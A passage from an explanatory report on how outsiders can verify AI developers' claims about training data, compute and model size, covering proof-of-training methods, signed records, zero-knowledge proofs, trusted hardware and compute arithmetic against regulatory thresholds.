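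Choi and colleagues list several limits. Their tests miss small additions of data and small direct changes to the weights. A developer might hide larger changes by misreporting settings, or combine forgeries in ways the researchers did not try. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, because a developer can't hash that data before training produces it. Many developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, so the protocol could cover only the earlier stages for their models.

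The tests caught the forgeries known in 2023, but both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data have since accepted a false run in at least one setting under the adaptive attack by Su and colleagues. Passing the memorisation tests is good evidence against careless forgery and moderate evidence against forgery by a motivated developer. Rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training makes that evidence considerably stronger.

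### Why additions are harder to find than omissions

A verifier can check whether a developer used the data it declared by testing whether the model memorised that data. Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. In the GPT-2 experiments, even 50% extra text made no visible difference to how well the model memorised the declared items. The extra text was detectable only indirectly, because extra training moves the weights further.

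The verifier also has to know how far the weights should have moved. Comparing a segment with its neighbours works if the developer added data to only one segment, but not if it added data to all of them, so Choi and colleagues rerun some random segments to establish a baseline. A modest addition to a few segments can still escape detection, because the extra movement is too small to notice and the random reruns will probably miss those segments. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a handful of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A single pirated novel could also go undetected, since it is a very small addition to 2 trillion tokens.

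Exact reproducibility removes part of this problem, because one undeclared document in a rerun step changes the hash, but the verifier still has to rerun that step. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close the gaps between checkpoints by recording a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and rerunning randomly chosen updates. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so a developer can't easily insert an undeclared update between them. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a signing program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if the developer is motivated to cheat.

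### A transcript can be true and still incomplete

In principle, a transcript can prove that the listed data is complete, which is necessary to support an exclusion claim. If the starting weights came from the seed and every step reproduces exactly, only the listed data, code and settings can have shaped the weights. The verifier could then search the data for a particular novel and trust a negative result. That result is weaker evidence if the verifier tolerates differences between the rerun and the original, or reruns only some steps.

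A transcript may be correct in every line but leave out the last part of training. For example, a developer could hand over an accurate record of Tern-7B's main training and omit a month of fine-tuning on a rival's chatbot replies. To rule this out, the verifier should compare the hash of the last checkpoint in the transcript with the hash of the released weights. If customers can reach the model only through a chat service, the verifier also needs evidence that the service runs those weights.

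The transcript may also begin too late to show where the data came from or how it was filtered. A rerun gives the same weights whether the developer licensed a book or pirated it, and whether a person or another model wrote a document. To check a claim that books were licensed, the verifier needs the contracts. To check a claim that duplicates were removed, the verifier needs the raw data and the filtering code, because the transcript may contain only the filtered data. A transcript for one model also doesn't show what the developer ran on other machines.

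A partial transcript can support a claim that certain data was used in training, but not a claim that other data was left out. For example, a developer might disclose only the order in which it trained on Wikipedia articles, for Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order. A match would not show what else was in the training data.

### What the verifier has to see

A full check gives the verifier the training data, code, settings and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. With a late checkpoint and its optimiser averages, a dishonest verifier could continue the training and produce a competing model. xAI went to court over a high-level summary of its data, so it seems unlikely to volunteer a transcript. The realistic verifiers are regulators with legal powers, court-appointed experts, and auditors whom the developer has chosen and bound to secrecy. The public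 then has to trust the verifier's honesty and competence instead of the developer's.

The developer can limit what it reveals. Choi and colleagues suggest that it first hand over only hashes, and supply the matching data and weights later on a secure cluster, where the verifier runs the tests. Jia and colleagues similarly let the developer withhold each item until the verifier selects a segment that contains it. If the verifier reruns a share r of the segments in each of E passes through the data, the expected share of the data it sees is

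1 − (1 − r)ᴱ

For a language model that trained on its data once, rerunning 5.9% of the segments reveals 5.9% of the data. For an image classifier that made 200 passes over its data, rerunning 1% of each pass reveals about 87%. Rerunning only part of the training is useful for checking that the developer did the training it described, but a verifier looking for one pirated book has to search all the data.

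Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, designed a check in which the verifier never sees the training data. Like Jia and colleagues, they want to establish who trained a model. The verifier receives the checkpoints and the training program, and generates artificial images that would move the weights along the same path. It then trains three new classifiers on these images and measures their accuracy on real ones. Only a genuine training history, not a forged one, should contain enough information about the real data to produce useful images.

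They compared honest records with seven forged ones on small image classifiers. When the verifier generated the most images (500 or 1,000, depending on the task), the honest record always had the highest accuracy, between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With fewer images, a forgery sometimes scored much higher than the honest record. The honest record's margin tended to be larger for bigger classifiers and harder tasks, but these results don't show whether the method would work on a language model. The method also picks the best of several competing records, which suits a dispute between an owner and a thief, but a verifier who has only Tern-7B's record has nothing to compare it with. Nor could the verifier tell from the artificial data whether the real data included a particular book.

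## Signed records, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A digital signature on a model card proves who approved the card, which exact file they approved, and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the card is true. If Tern-7B's developer signs a card that lists licensed books, but the books came from a pirate library, the signature is still valid.

To sign a file, the developer generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible. Anyone who steals the private key can sign as the developer, so the signature identifies a key, not a person.

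### A signed record of a training run

A signature is more useful if it covers the model as well as the card. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying claims about training to the exact weights that the training produced. The design uses in-toto, a standard format for signed statements about how software was made, and Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore links a signature to an identity, such as an email account, and can record it in a public log.

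1. When training ends, the developer's software hashes the weights file.
2. It writes a statement about that hash. The statement gives the versions or hashes of the datasets, the training code, the supporting software, the main settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training log.
3. The developer signs the statement through Sigstore.
4. The public log adds the signature and the time to the end of its list.
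5. A customer who downloads Tern-7B hashes the file, checks that the hash matches the one in the statement, and checks the signature and the log entry.

The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter old ones unnoticed. It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the current log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order. This only works if somebody saves the roots and compares them.

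Such a record guards against several kinds of later falsification. If a novelist sues and the developer then deletes "licensed books" from its record, the original statement is still in the log. The developer can't backdate a new statement either. If someone uploads altered weights under the name Tern-7B, the file's hash won't match the one in the record. And if a thief signs with the developer's identity, the developer can find the unfamiliar entry in the log.

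But the developer can lie in the first version, and the log will preserve the lie. It can hash a copy of the dataset with the pirated books removed, or write that it removed duplicates when nobody ran the filter. Software that records each step automatically would make careless errors less likely, but a developer who wants to lie controls that software too.

The record can still help a court if the developer hashed its real dataset, because it can't later hand over a cleaned-up version.

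Tan and colleagues mainly want to protect companies that download other people's models. They propose an automatic gate that allows, blocks or quarantines each model before use. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no signing identity, in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing. Tan and colleagues haven't yet measured how often the gate would stop harmless models, and they acknowledge that it depends on suppliers choosing to sign their models.

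### Proving the training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof can establish much more than a signature can. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a computation as stated, without revealing the private inputs. The developer could in principle prove that a particular dataset produced Tern-7B's weights without showing the verifier the dataset or the weights.

Most of these proofs convert the computation into equations between polynomials. An honest computation makes the two sides of each equation identical. If the developer cheated, the two sides are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The verifier can therefore check a single random point:

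chance that a false claim passes ≤ d / number of possible points

With a degree of one million and 2²⁵⁵ possible points, this chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁷¹. Real systems combine many such checks and add random values to hide the inputs, but this is the main reason a short proof can cover a very long computation.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply this to fine-tuning in five stages.

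1. The developer publishes a hash of the starting weights, a hash of the training rules, and the root of a Merkle tree over the data. Each item's hash covers its text and its labels for source and licence.
2. A fixed procedure selects the items for each training step. The developer proves that they belong to the tree. With a billion items, this takes only about 30 hashes per item, or less than a kilobyte.
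3. For each step, the developer proves that the update follows from those items and the training rules. The proof links the hash of the weights before the step to the hash afterwards.
4. Software combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks the final proof against the published hashes.

To reduce computation, the developer leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them, called an adapter. The adapter stores two narrow tables whose product gives the changes to a layer, instead of one full table of changes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 65,536 entries.

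On a server with several GPUs, proving one training step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. The larger training set had 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at 64 examples per step, so proving one pass at rank 8 would take about 15 hours if the server proved the steps one after another. The proof system also requires simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity by 2.2% to 3.0%.

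This is good evidence that developers could prove some fine-tuning jobs today. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate or another setting partway through, the proof failed immediately. But the proof starts from a public model and doesn't cover that model's own training, which usually used most of the data.

Proving a full training run is far harder, because every weight changes at every step. Kaizen, a system from 2024, produces such proofs for deep neural networks. The process is slow even for very simple models. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier system that needed 72 seconds for one pass over about 262,000 records with logistic regression, a basic statistical model with one weight per input.

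### Proving that somebody approved the dataset

Some systems avoid the cost by proving less. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, consider a hospital that approves datasets and a company that fine-tunes a model on them. The hospital signs a description of each dataset, including its Merkle root. Along with each reply, the company then sends the user a proof of four facts:

- the hospital's signature on the description is valid;
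- the company correctly computed a fingerprint of the change in the weights;
- the change equals the final weights minus the starting weights;
- the proof belongs to this question and this reply.

For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, generating the proof on a MacBook Air took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32. Checking it took 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. These times may be wrong, because the paper reports exactly the same figures for an experiment that varied the number of datasets instead of the number of layers, and at least one set is probably a mistake.

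The larger problem is that none of the four facts concerns training. The fingerprint multiplies each change in the weights by a number derived from the signed description and adds up the results:

fingerprint = Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + … + Δₙvₙ

Here Δ is the change in a weight and v is the derived number. The company can compute this for any change. If it obtains the hospital's signed dataset but trains on pirated medical textbooks instead, it can still subtract the starting weights from the final ones, compute the fingerprint and attach the valid signature, and all four checks will pass.

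Namazi and colleagues say that their method guarantees that the model was exposed to the approved data, but they formally define forgery only as using a description that the authority never signed. The method is fast because it does not cover the updates to the weights, which a verifier of training data most needs to check. A verifier should therefore check whether any "proof of provenance" covers those updates or only somebody's approval of a dataset.

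### A proposal for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to apply such proofs to the largest models. It cites an earlier estimate that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. For Tern-7B, which took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, that would be about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

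Their design requires proofs only for the training steps that an auditor challenges. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, the developer's chips hash some of the intermediate results of every step, and a device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines. Without this device, the developer would produce all the hashes and could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The auditor then picks steps to challenge, and the developer reruns each one and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the published hashes.

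The auditor gets the benefit of a rerun without seeing the data. But like ordinary transcript reruns, the design checks only a sample of steps, so it can miss a rare false one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and that the scheme would add roughly 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Nobody has built such a system, and the cost estimate leaves out generating the proofs. Most of the estimated cost comes from making training exactly repeatable. This added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, and they apply that range to a model with 405 billion weights. Existing settings for making one common method of splitting layers among chips repeatable lose 64% to 89% of the communication bandwidth, and the cost estimate assumes that engineers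 will find a better way.

The proposal lists 13 open problems and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models. Solar Open 100B and Pangu Pro MoE, whose ancestry people disputed, are both mixture-of-experts models.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about which code it ran on which inputs. Running the training program inside one takes much less computation than proving mathematically that somebody ran it. A training run in Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, has five steps.

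1. The chip loads the training program into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is the program's *measurement*.
2. The program hashes the training data, the settings and the model design as it reads them.
3. It trains the model. The machine's owner and operating system can't interfere with the protected memory.
4. The program hashes the finished weights. The hardware signs all these hashes together with the measurement, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
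5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a training program that somebody has reviewed.

Changing a line of the program changes the measurement, and adding a dataset changes the data hash. If the developer continues training elsewhere, the hash of the released weights no longer matches the report.

The hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and 0.01% or less for the larger jobs. Duddu and colleagues used the same job already running in protected memory as their baseline, so these figures exclude any time added by the protection itself. They also used an ordinary server processor and models with at most 14.7 million weights. A text model with 2 million weights took 59 hours to train.

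Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) measured the full overhead on faster hardware in *EXCLAVEFL*, a study of federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its own data. Any of them could skip a step or use different data. Most trusted hardware also depends on keeping certain keys secret in protected memory, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak such secrets. Their design therefore keeps the signing key in a separate security processor, so reports stay trustworthy even if someone reads everything in the protected memory.

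The ExclaveFL system signs a record of each operation, with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links the records by matching the output of one operation to the input of the next. If a hospital promises to filter out personal information but trains on the raw data, the hash of its training data won't match any of the filter's outputs. The auditor can detect this without seeing any patient records. The auditor could check 1,000 rounds of training by 100 participants in 19 seconds.

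This makes ExclaveFL useful for claims about procedure, which are otherwise hard to test. In one experiment, a filter for harmful text added about 2% to the training time. The record proves that the filter ran but not that it caught all the harmful text.

ExclaveFL reduced training speed by less than 12% on six small models, compared with training without protection. One was the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which Guo and colleagues trained on Nvidia H100 GPUs. These GPUs can join the processor's protected environment and encrypt the traffic between GPU and processor. The full design needs a small change to the chip maker's software, so the researchers measured a substitute with similar speed and slightly weaker security. ExclaveFL doesn't protect against advanced physical attacks on the hardware, which matters because the developer usually owns the machine.

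### Who can check an attested run

Training that the hardware signs for in this way is called attested training. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that it moves the verifier's trust from the developer to the chip maker. That is often an improvement, since a chip maker has less reason to lie about one customer's data. But the verifier must also trust that the hardware resists attack. Zingg and colleagues write that, as of October 2026, researchers had shown attested training only for fine-tuning and small models, though protected GPUs may soon remove that limit.

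They also argue that the public can fully check an attested run only if the developer publishes its data, code and weights. A signed report identifies the data only by its hash. If Tern-7B's developer keeps the data secret, a customer learns that the run used a fixed dataset but can't tell how many novels it contained.

Developers of fully open models therefore gain the most. Anyone can already search their data, but outsiders can't afford to retrain the model to confirm that this data produced the weights. An attested training run would provide that confirmation. These developers also take a legal risk, because anyone can search the published data for copyrighted work. Zingg and colleagues report that this risk has already led developers to publish less training data.

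A closed developer could still satisfy a regulator or auditor by showing them the files in confidence. It might also be able to give the public narrower evidence, in the form of signed measurements of its secret data. Laminator can sign a measurement such as the share of women in a dataset, as long as the verifier trusts the measuring program. A developer could use the same method to run a published search program over its secret data and release a signed statement that the program found no passages from a particular novel. If the data hash matches the one in the training report, the search covered the data that the training program used.

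This would be one of the few practical ways to support an exclusion claim without revealing the data. The search program would have to look for similar text, not just files with the same hash, and it could still miss a paraphrase or translation.

Customers of a chat service can't hash the model's weights because they never receive them. But Laminator can sign each reply together with the hash of the weights that produced it. Signing in hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds, a delay that a chatbot's users would hardly notice.

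### One false label under all three methods

Suppose an employee of Tern-7B's developer copies 40,000 pirated books into a folder called "licensed books". The training software reads the folder and labels every file in it "licensed".

The developer signs the record and enters it in a public log. The signature is valid and the dataset hash correctly covers all 40,000 books, but the label is false.

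The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run (assume this is feasible). The proof correctly establishes that the committed data produced the weights. Akgül and colleagues' system can also enforce rules about labels, such as a limit on medical examples or a ban on certain licences. The data would satisfy a ban on unlicensed books here, because the system checks the developer's label and cannot check the contract behind it.

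Finally, the developer repeats the run on trusted hardware. The chip hashes the folder, trains the model and signs the result, but this does not reveal that the books labelled "licensed" are pirated.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record in a public log | The developer made this statement about these weights by this date | Every fact in the statement, including that the dataset hash covers all the data |
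| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data and starting weights produced the final weights under the stated rules | The labels on the data, the history of the starting weights, and the proof software |
| Attested training | The measured program turned the hashed data into the hashed weights | The labels on the data, the history of any starting weights, the review of the program, the chip maker and the hardware |

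Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware are much stronger than signed records against a developer who trains on one dataset and reports another. But none of the three methods detects the false label, because they don't check how the books got into the folder.

Someone who knows where the data came from has to supply that evidence. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers for facts such as a dataset's origin, and ZKPROV relies on an authority assumed to be honest. For Tern-7B, each publisher could sign the hashes of the books it had licensed to the developer. The training program could then reject any file whose hash no publisher had signed, including the 40,000 pirated books, and an attested run would prove that the program had applied this rule.

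The verifier would then have to trust the publishers, who might be mistaken about which rights they own but have little reason to help the developer hide piracy. The employee could also move the books to the folder for public web pages, where nobody expects a signature. The verifier would have to search the web data for books to catch that.

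## Checking claims about compute and model size

A developer can hide its use of pirated books more easily than its use of compute, because training a large model takes a lot of chips and electricity, which usually come from other companies. Claims about compute can also be checked against each other, because simple arithmetic links a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and the hours its chips ran.

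### Two estimates of the same total

A verifier who knows the size of the model and its training data can estimate the compute with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

To process a token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights during training takes about four more per weight. The active weights are those the model uses for a given token, which means all of them in an ordinary model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model.

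A verifier who knows the hardware can estimate the same total another way:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations the chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is often between 30% and 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Recent Nvidia chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the verifier has to ask which format the developer used.

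For Tern-7B, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the figure on its card. This is weak evidence that the figure is true, since the developer probably did the same multiplication. If the developer had trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, it could have halved both the token count and the compute figure, and they would still agree. Chip-hours are more useful because they come from separate records. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so at 40% utilisation the run should have taken about 59,000 H100 hours. An invoice for 120,000 hours would be a good reason to ask the developer to explain the difference.

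### Solar Open 2's two million hours

Upstage gives enough figures on Solar Open 2's card to compare the two estimates. The model has 15 billion active weights out of 250 billion, and Upstage reports about 12 trillion pre-training tokens and 2 million hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Two million chip-hours is 7.2 billion seconds, so each chip averaged about 150 trillion useful operations per second. A B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion, so utilisation was roughly 7%. At 35% to 40% utilisation, the chips could have done five or six times the declared training in the same hours.

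That is a large gap, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. It has many possible innocent explanations, and several may apply at once:

- The rule of thumb leaves out part of the work. It ignores the cost of comparing tokens with each other, which is probably around 1% on texts of 4,000 tokens but could be several times the rest of the cost on texts of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts. Many developers also save memory by repeating part of each calculation, which raises the 6 to about 8.
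- Training may have been inefficient. The model has 320 experts to route tokens between and an unusual mix of attention layers, and standard software may not run such a design well.
- Some runs may have failed, or Upstage may have restarted from earlier checkpoints. The hours would then include work that never reached the final model.
- The hours may include later training. The 12 trillion tokens are explicitly for pre-training, but the card labels the hours only as "Training GPU Time". In reinforcement learning the model writes long answers one token at a time, which typically uses a small share of a chip's peak speed.
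- Upstage reused some weights from Solar Open 1. Reuse should save hours overall, but testing different ways to transfer the weights would take some, and the total might even include work on the earlier model.

The last explanation wouldn't account for the whole gap by itself. Solar Open 1 has 12 billion active weights, and Upstage trained it on about 20 trillion tokens, which comes to another 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 2 million hours covered both models completely, utilisation would still be only about 16%.

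The next step is to ask Upstage to break down the hours by stage. A developer hiding extra training would have had little reason to publish any hours.

The comparison is much more conclusive when the hours are too few, because a developer can use chips inefficiently but can't run them above their peak speed. If the card had listed 50,000 hours, the chips would have needed to run at about 130% of their peak speed even with 8-bit arithmetic, so the hours, the tokens or the number of active weights would have to be wrong.

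### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

A compute figure can be accurate and still mislead readers who don't know what it covers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Its technical report assumed a rental price of $2 per hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Many readers took this as the cost of developing the model, and in January 2025 it contributed to a sharp fall in the share prices of American chip companies.

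DeepSeek counted 2.664 million hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for later training. It said the figure left out earlier research and small-scale experiments. Critics pointed out that it also left out salaries, data, failed attempts and buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

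Both figures could be accurate, because one is the rental price of the final training run and the other is what a company spent on equipment used for many models. A verifier should therefore write down what each total includes before comparing it with anything.

The pre-training hours pass the arithmetic check comfortably:

| | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 15 billion | 37 billion |
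| Pre-training tokens | About 12 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2 million (stages not stated) | 2.664 million (pre-training only) |
| Operations per second per chip | 150 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Share of 16-bit peak speed | 7% | 35% |

DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and its utilisation would be about 17% measured against the 8-bit peak. Solar Open 2's utilisation is much lower on either measure, but the hours in the two rows may not include the same things.

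### Why a developer might understate its compute

Some laws place extra duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such a threshold as a first filter to identify models that regulators should be told about and examine more closely. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028.

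California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the National Law Review, anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy it, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the most demanding duties.

A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could put it below California's threshold of 10²⁶ by understating the total by a tenth. A verifier whose estimate could be off by a factor of two could not reliably detect this, because even an estimate of 1.9 × 10²⁶ would be compatible with a true figure just below the threshold.

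A developer may be able to mislead readers about compute without publishing a false number. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total counted under the law includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. A card that lists only "pre-training compute: 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP" is true, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts the model over the law's 10²⁶ threshold. The verifier should ask for the compute used in every stage, and whether the figure includes failed runs and the compute that other models used to write synthetic training data.

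This motive does not appear to apply to Solar Open 2. Even if its chips had run at 40% of peak for all 2 million hours, its training compute would have been about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

California's legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider, among other things, whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

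### Estimates that were too high

Outsiders regularly estimate the compute behind commercial models from prices, chip purchases and test scores. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*; Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of falling pre-training loss in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Radar Digital also reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification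 from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to that post, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 training tokens per weight:

6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov thought 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per weight more likely:

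6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Neither assumption changed by much more than a factor of two, but the total fell to a quarter of its earlier value. The number of weights affects the total twice, under the assumption that the amount of text grows with the model. Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation from 60–70% to perhaps 40%, and changed the number format from 8-bit to 16-bit. Developers normally keep all four quantities secret.

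An outside estimate above a threshold is therefore very weak evidence that a developer understated its compute. Several estimates that agree may not be much stronger evidence, since estimators often share assumptions. Nesov's revised figure can't confirm Kaplan's statement, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it. The statement is itself an attestation, and it covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

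### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Customers of a chat service can only estimate how many weights its model has, usually from the service's speed and price. Speed and price also depend on the chips, the number of customers served at once and the company's profit margin, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate size from a model's knowledge of obscure facts instead. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can't work out the year in which a provincial university opened. It has to store that fact, and earlier research suggests that a model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, put them to 93 open models of known size, and fitted a straight line:

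accuracy = α × log₁₀(number of weights) + β

Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measured its accuracy and found the size that corresponded to it on this trend line.

The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights, a figure that circulated widely online. Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the code and found two serious problems. One was that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper stated that a model's score at each level could fall below zero. Because the scoring took off a point for each wrong answer, the rounding helped small models most, as they guess wrongly more often. This flattened the line relating accuracy to model size, so each extra point of accuracy implied a larger jump in size. Ten more percentage points implied a model about 4.8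 times as large with the rounding, compared with about 2.3 times without it.

They also found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, with Greenland as the only accepted answer, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion weights. Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe that figure either. They think the basic idea is sound, but they take the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

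Li's revised version removes 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The range is wide because accuracy rises only 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, so an error of five points roughly doubles or halves the estimate. Estimates above a trillion weights are also based on only two open models of that size.

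The method does better on models of known size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. Some errors were much larger. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion weights and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

A developer could deliberately make a model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions. This already seems to happen by accident. The estimates for successive Claude Opus models fall from 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and Li attributes this to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. A low estimate therefore can't refute a claim that a model is large, but a very high one would be better evidence against a claim that a model is small, provided the service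 wasn't looking up answers on the web. For example, it would be hard to believe that a model had 7 billion weights if it scored like one with 300 billion.

An estimate of a model's size is not enough to calculate its training compute, even if the estimate is perfect. The compute formula uses the number of active weights, but a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge tracks its total number of weights more closely. Using Solar Open 2's total of 250 billion weights in the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

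### Bills, power and chip counts

A verifier with legal powers or the developer's cooperation can get much better evidence from the hardware. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices should show how many it rented, of what type and for how long. The developer can't alter the cloud company's copies, so it would need that company's help to fake the records. The invoices already exist, and a court can order both companies to produce them. But they don't show what the developer ran on the chips, and a developer that owns its data centres doesn't receive any.

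For those developers, a verifier can count the chips and check the count against purchase records. The count limits how much compute the developer could have used for training in a given period. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A developer with access to only 5,000 H100s would have needed at least about 19 months.

Electricity meter readings provide another check. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, those 70 million H100-hours use about 100 gigawatt-hours. A data centre that used a tenth of that can't have hosted the whole run. High consumption is much weaker evidence that the run took place there, because running models for customers also uses power.

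To separate training from other work, the verifier needs records of what each chip was doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their chip-hours, recording the type of chip, the user, and either the code and data or the model involved. The companies would convert the hours into a common unit and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much went to research, customers and other uses. An outside auditor would check the result. Such a log would also show how many chip-hours each stage of a training run used, a breakdown that Solar Open 2's card lacks.

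Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen don't think their basic scheme could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, but this is an estimate, not a trial result. An error of 6% would be small enough to catch most serious understatements, but not a developer only slightly over a threshold.

Companies have started to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

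### Chips that keep their own logs

A company controls the software that produces its logs. Yonadav Shavit, one of the researchers behind proof-of-training-data, proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves keep a record.

1. From time to time, each chip hashes the weights it is working on and stores the hash where the chip's owner can't alter it.
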